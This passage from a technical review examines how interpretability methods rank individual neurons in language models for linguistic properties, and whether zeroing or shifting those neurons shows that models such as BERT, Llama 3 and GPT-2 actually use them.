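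Two random sets of these sizes from 768 neurons have an average overlap of about 0.02, which is consistent with the random score. Chance therefore does not explain the agreement among the leading methods. In one comparison on BERT, linguistic correlation analysis and Probeless overlapped by 66%. Antverg and Belinkov also found that these two methods usually overlapped more with each other than either did with the Gaussian method.

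In the last layer, the agreement weakens for the two methods with an L1 penalty. These are the NeuronVote scores for layers 6 and 12:

| Method | BERT, 6 | BERT, 12 | RoBERTa, 6 | RoBERTa, 12 | XLM-R, 6 | XLM-R, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic correlation analysis | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
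| Probeless | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |

The researchers think the neurons of the last layer are highly correlated. Because the L1 penalty picks arbitrarily among similar neurons, this would explain why ridge overtakes linguistic correlation analysis in RoBERTa and XLM-R. They call Probeless the most consistent method, although linguistic correlation analysis scored higher on semantic tags in layers 1 and 6 of BERT.

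However, agreement doesn't make a ranking correct. The researchers point out that similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote the rest. Linguistic correlation analysis and the lasso are close to being a lobby. Both use an L1 penalty with λ1 = 0.01, and linguistic correlation analysis adds only an L2 penalty with the same constant. For a weight of 0.1, the L2 penalty is a tenth of the L1 penalty, so the two probes minimise almost the same loss and each adds votes to the other's ranking.

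Probeless and strong L1 penalties also share a bias towards neurons with a wide range of activations, whether or not these separate the labels best. The study's appendix includes a variant of Probeless that divides the difference in averages by the neuron's range on the labelled words. It scored lower than Probeless in every layer and model tested, for example 0.328 against 0.580 in the last layer of RoBERTa. This could mean that some of the agreement came from the scale of the activations, but the variant may also just be a worse ranking, because a few extreme activations can distort a neuron's range.

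Voting also ranks the methods differently from the accuracy tests. Ridge selects the most predictive neurons in the small-set comparison, yet gets fewer votes than the lasso. The Gaussian method gets the fewest votes, although Antverg and Belinkov found that even the linear probe performed better on small sets chosen by the Gaussian method than on those chosen by the linear ranking. A greedy search that skips near-copies will overlap less with methods that list them together, so a low vote can result from avoiding redundancy as well as from choosing badly.

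## Whether the model uses the neurons ranked highest

A probe can read information from a neuron that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a neuron in layer 6 separates nouns from verbs perfectly, but every later part of the model gives it a weight of zero. Linguistic correlation analysis may rank this neuron first, yet changing its activation would not change the output. Only a test that changes the running model can show whether the model uses a neuron.

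### Removing neurons from a translation model

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues ran this kind of test on an English-to-French translation model. They set more and more of its neurons to zero and measured how far BLEU fell, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. They removed neurons from the top of the linguistic rankings for parts of speech and for semantic tags, and from the top and the bottom of the cross-model ranking, which favours neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models.

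Removing the top 50 neurons of the cross-model ranking (2.5% of the total) lowered the translation models' BLEU scores by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered them by 0.5. Removing neurons in the order of either linguistic ranking, for semantic tags or for parts of speech, did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking but more than starting from the bottom. Following the semantic ranking did slightly more damage than following the part-of-speech ranking.

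This is weak evidence that translation depends on the linguistic neurons in particular, because the comparison doesn't include a random ordering of neurons. A random ordering would probably also fall between the two extremes, since it would mix neurons that matter to translation with neurons that don't.

BLEU also doesn't measure what kind of information the model lost. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) found that a word's position in the sentence explained 92% and 88% of the variance in the activations of the top two cross-model neurons in one English-to-Spanish model. A model that loses position information may mistranslate every sentence, but losing a tense neuron may only make it get some verbs wrong. Removing grammatical neurons could therefore lower BLEU only slightly even if the model relies on them.

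Changing a neuron and looking for one particular error is more informative. Bau and colleagues did this for tense, number and gender, and could control all three in the translations, with varying success. They also found indirect evidence that translation models develop tense neurons because translation requires them. They started from a neuron in an English-to-Arabic model that was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, and looked for its closest counterpart in other models. In seven of the 14 other translation models, the counterpart was that model's best predictor of tense. In two of three models trained only to copy English, the counterpart was useless for predicting tense, but the third did have a tense neuron, so translation can't be the only cause.

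### Zeroing and shifting neurons in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov object that earlier studies of individual neurons evaluated rankings by the information the neurons encode and neglected whether the model uses it. In their test, they give multilingual BERT a sentence and change the top k neurons of layer 2, 7 or 12 for every word that has a certain attribute, such as gender. The model then runs its remaining layers as usual and predicts a word at each position. The researchers don't hide any words, so the model's task is to reproduce words it has already seen.

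If the neurons encode tense and the model uses them for it, changing them should turn "makes" into "made". "Make" and "prepared" would not count, because the change should affect only the tense. The researchers report the share of all predictions that keep the right lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but have the wrong value of the attribute. They used automatic tools to identify the lemma and the attribute value in English, Spanish and French.

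They changed the neurons in two ways. One was to set them to zero. The other was to shift them towards the average of another label:

new activation = old activation + α (q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z) is the neuron's average activation for words with the current label, and q(z′) is its average for words with the target label. The factor α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. If the top neuron averages 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones, a masculine word's activation of 1 becomes 1 + 8 × (−2) = −15. The researchers chose 8 after trying maximum values from 1 to 12. Higher values changed the attribute more often but also caused more unrelated errors.

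For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking, which is based on differences in average activation, changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking changed only the gender in 0% of predictions and raised the error rate to 1%. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. After they had zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

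The model may still use the neurons despite these results. In the example above, zero is halfway between the masculine and feminine averages, so zeroing the neuron removes evidence for masculine without adding any for feminine, and other neurons still carry the gender. Shifting, by contrast, can overstate how much the model relies on a neuron. An activation of −15 is far outside the normal range, so a changed output shows that later layers respond to the neuron, but not how much they rely on it at ordinary values.

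The next table compares the three rankings in multilingual BERT. It gives the share of predictions with the right lemma but the wrong value, at the point where shifting more neurons hardly raised that share. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets. For linguistic correlation analysis, the researchers again sorted neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels.

| Attribute and layer | Linguistic correlation analysis | Gaussian | Probeless |
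|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
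| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Across all eight combinations of language and attribute, each tested at three layers, linguistic correlation analysis did better than the Gaussian ranking in 20 of 24 cases and tied in two. In XLM-R it did better in all 24. In models trained on a single language it did better in 15, worse in five and the same in four. But with small sets of neurons, even the linear probe had been more accurate when it used the neurons chosen by the Gaussian method. So the neurons that let a probe read an attribute most accurately are not always the ones that best change it in the output.

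Probeless did better than linguistic correlation analysis in 19 of the 24 cases in multilingual BERT, usually with fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. The results were closer in XLM-R, where Probeless did better in 11 cases and linguistic correlation analysis in eight, with five ties.

The test favours Probeless, though. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between the neuron's averages for the two labels, and Probeless ranks neurons by this same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of k neurons gives a larger total shift. The Probeless neurons may therefore have a larger effect on the output just because the test shifts them further. This may also explain some of the lead of linguistic correlation analysis over the Gaussian method, because the top neurons of linguistic correlation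 analysis usually overlap more with those of Probeless. One could remove this advantage by scaling the shifts so that every ranking's neurons move by the same total amount.

English tense is an exception to the success of Probeless. Linguistic correlation analysis had the higher share for tense at all three layers of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and an English-only BERT, though it often needed more neurons to reach that share.

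The researchers also shifted random neurons, which sometimes raised the error rate a little, and bottom-ranked neurons, which had no effect. For Probeless, the bottom-ranked result was certain in advance, because those neurons have almost the same average for every label and so hardly move. The random result is better evidence that all three rankings find neurons with an unusual influence on the attribute.

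### Disabling grammar neurons in newer models

Researchers have since zeroed grammatical neurons in larger models and compared the damage with that from zeroing random neurons. They did not select the grammatical neurons by probe weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about linguistic correlation analysis.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 8B. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, then scored each neuron by integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps (here ten) and adds up the effect on the probability of the output. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the probability on average,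 its score is 0.1.

For each sentence, they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. They then took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often for each word class, and used a chi-squared test to discard those that appeared about equally often for all four classes, relative to the number of sentences in each. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the class of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for equally many random neurons in each layer:

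| Class of the next word | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly matter to the model's predictions. But integrated gradients selects neurons for their influence on the output, so random neurons are a weak comparison. Disabling any set of influential neurons might often change the next word, and a different word often belongs to a different class. Only the chi-squared test checked for a link to grammar, and it removed just 1,395 of 6,623 candidates. Comparing the effect of disabling those 1,395 with the effect of disabling an equal number of the selected neurons would show whether the link to word class makes a difference. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also disabled the neurons for all four classes together, so the experiment can't show that verb neurons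 affect verbs in particular.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied the layer outputs of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. These are the same kind of neuron that linguistic correlation analysis usually ranks. They used the 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP, each of which tests one grammatical phenomenon. For each type, they recorded the size of every neuron's activation on the last token and ran a t-test, which divides the difference in average size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by the uncertainty of that difference. They took the neurons with the highest scores in half of the pairs, set them to zero, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

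| Share of neurons zeroed | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

With 1% of the neurons, the selected ones do over four times as much damage as random ones, but with 5% they do only about a fifth more. The losses also differ widely between models. At 1%, Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost 0.76 and its effects were inconsistent across phenomena. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points.

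Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the 1% test, setting neurons to an average activation instead of zero. This lowered the score by 7.88 points for the selected neurons and 5.82 for random ones, a much smaller gap than with zero. They describe the replacement as a neuron's typical value for grammatical sentences, but they seem to have used one average over all neurons and layers. In five of the seven models, this average was so close to zero that the two tests were nearly the same. The larger drop for random neurons than in the zero test therefore probably comes from the other two, GPT-2 and Gemma, where the shared average may be far from many neurons' typical values.

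The selection was very stable. The top 1% of neurons from the two halves of the sentence pairs overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. The chunking rankings of Arps and colleagues shared only 21% of the top 1% after a third of the words had changed, though BLiMP's sentences come from templates and are much more alike. A t-test scores each neuron separately, so near-copies of a neuron don't affect its score, whereas in a probe they can affect its weight. However, the phenomena with the most stable neurons were not the ones where zeroing did the most damage, so a repeatable ranking doesn't necessarily identify neurons the model depends on.

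The same study compared the selected neurons across languages. In Gemma, 10.0% of the top 1% of neurons for agreement phenomena in English were also in the top 1% for Russian, and 2.2% were in the top 1% for Chinese, compared with 1% expected by chance. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammars tended to share more neurons for subject-verb agreement. These overlaps don't show that the model uses the shared neurons in both languages. One could test that by disabling the neurons selected for Russian and measuring how much worse the model performs in English.

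Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used the same t-test in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, on small GPT-2 models they had each trained on English and one of 15 other languages. They selected the top 5% of neurons within the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on English BLiMP by about 3 points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by less than 1. But when they selected and zeroed 5% of the neurons in the layer outputs instead, accuracy fell no more than it did with random neurons.

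This may be because each layer adds to the vector it receives. A position in the output of layer 6 therefore contains everything the first six layers have added to it. Zeroing the position removes all of this, whether or not it concerns grammar, whereas zeroing a neuron inside a feed-forward block removes only that neuron's contribution.

Zeroing the selected neurons in the layer outputs did more damage when a translation of the sentence into the other language came before it, lowering performance by nearly 5 points. Issam and colleagues suggest that models can often repair damage in later layers, but that the translation moves the grammatical neurons into the last layers, where it is too late for repair. In the same setting, zeroing neurons that the t-test selected both with and without the translation did more than twice as much damage as zeroing neurons that it selected only with the translation.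 Researchers who use linguistic correlation analysis could similarly rank neurons on several different samples of text and test those that always come near the top.

Set size is also a problem for linguistic correlation analysis. Durrani and colleagues found that 4% of BERT's neurons were sufficient for parts of speech and 15% for CCG supertags. Disabling around 5% of the layer outputs at random already does almost as much damage as disabling the same number of selected ones. To find out whether a model uses its top-ranked neurons, researchers would probably have to disable far fewer of them.

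### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

If models used the syntax that probes find, models with more accurate syntactic probes might make better grammatical judgments. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on whole vectors to recover dependency trees, then compared each model's probe score with its accuracy on BLiMP. They did not rank or change neurons.

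Their main probe learns a matrix that transforms each word's vector so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors matches the number of links between the words in the tree. The researchers then connect the words so that the total distance is as small as possible, and they score the probe by the share of correct links. They also trained a variant of this probe and a third probe that predicts which word each word depends on.

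None of the three scores significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. For the main probe, a score 10 points higher went with an accuracy 1.3 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.117). The score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. For the probe that predicts which word each word depends on, the slope was zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined BLiMP's groups of phenomena separately. Only agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to was significantly related to any probe's score. They warn that even this relationship may be spurious. Their control probe, which learns word similarities unrelated to sentence structure, also predicted accuracy on one group, irregular word forms.

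They also found little connection within individual models. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they identified the link in the tree that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, finding this link and choosing the grammatical sentence matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is close to the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses.

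A comparison of 32 models can't rule out that some of them use the syntax a probe finds. Probe scores would also fail to predict accuracy if all the models used that syntax equally well and differed in other abilities, such as their knowledge of irregular words. But the results do mean that a high probe score is poor evidence of how well a model handles grammar. Linguistic correlation analysis is open to the same doubt, because its rankings come from probes trained only to predict the correct labels.

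The most direct evidence that models use the neurons at the top of those rankings is still Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, which shifted neurons in BERT and similar models. A stronger test would compare perhaps 50 neurons from the top of a linguistic ranking with random neurons from the same layers that have a similar range of activations. Researchers would shift both sets by the same total amount, keep the activations within their normal range, and count changes in the chosen attribute separately from all other errors.
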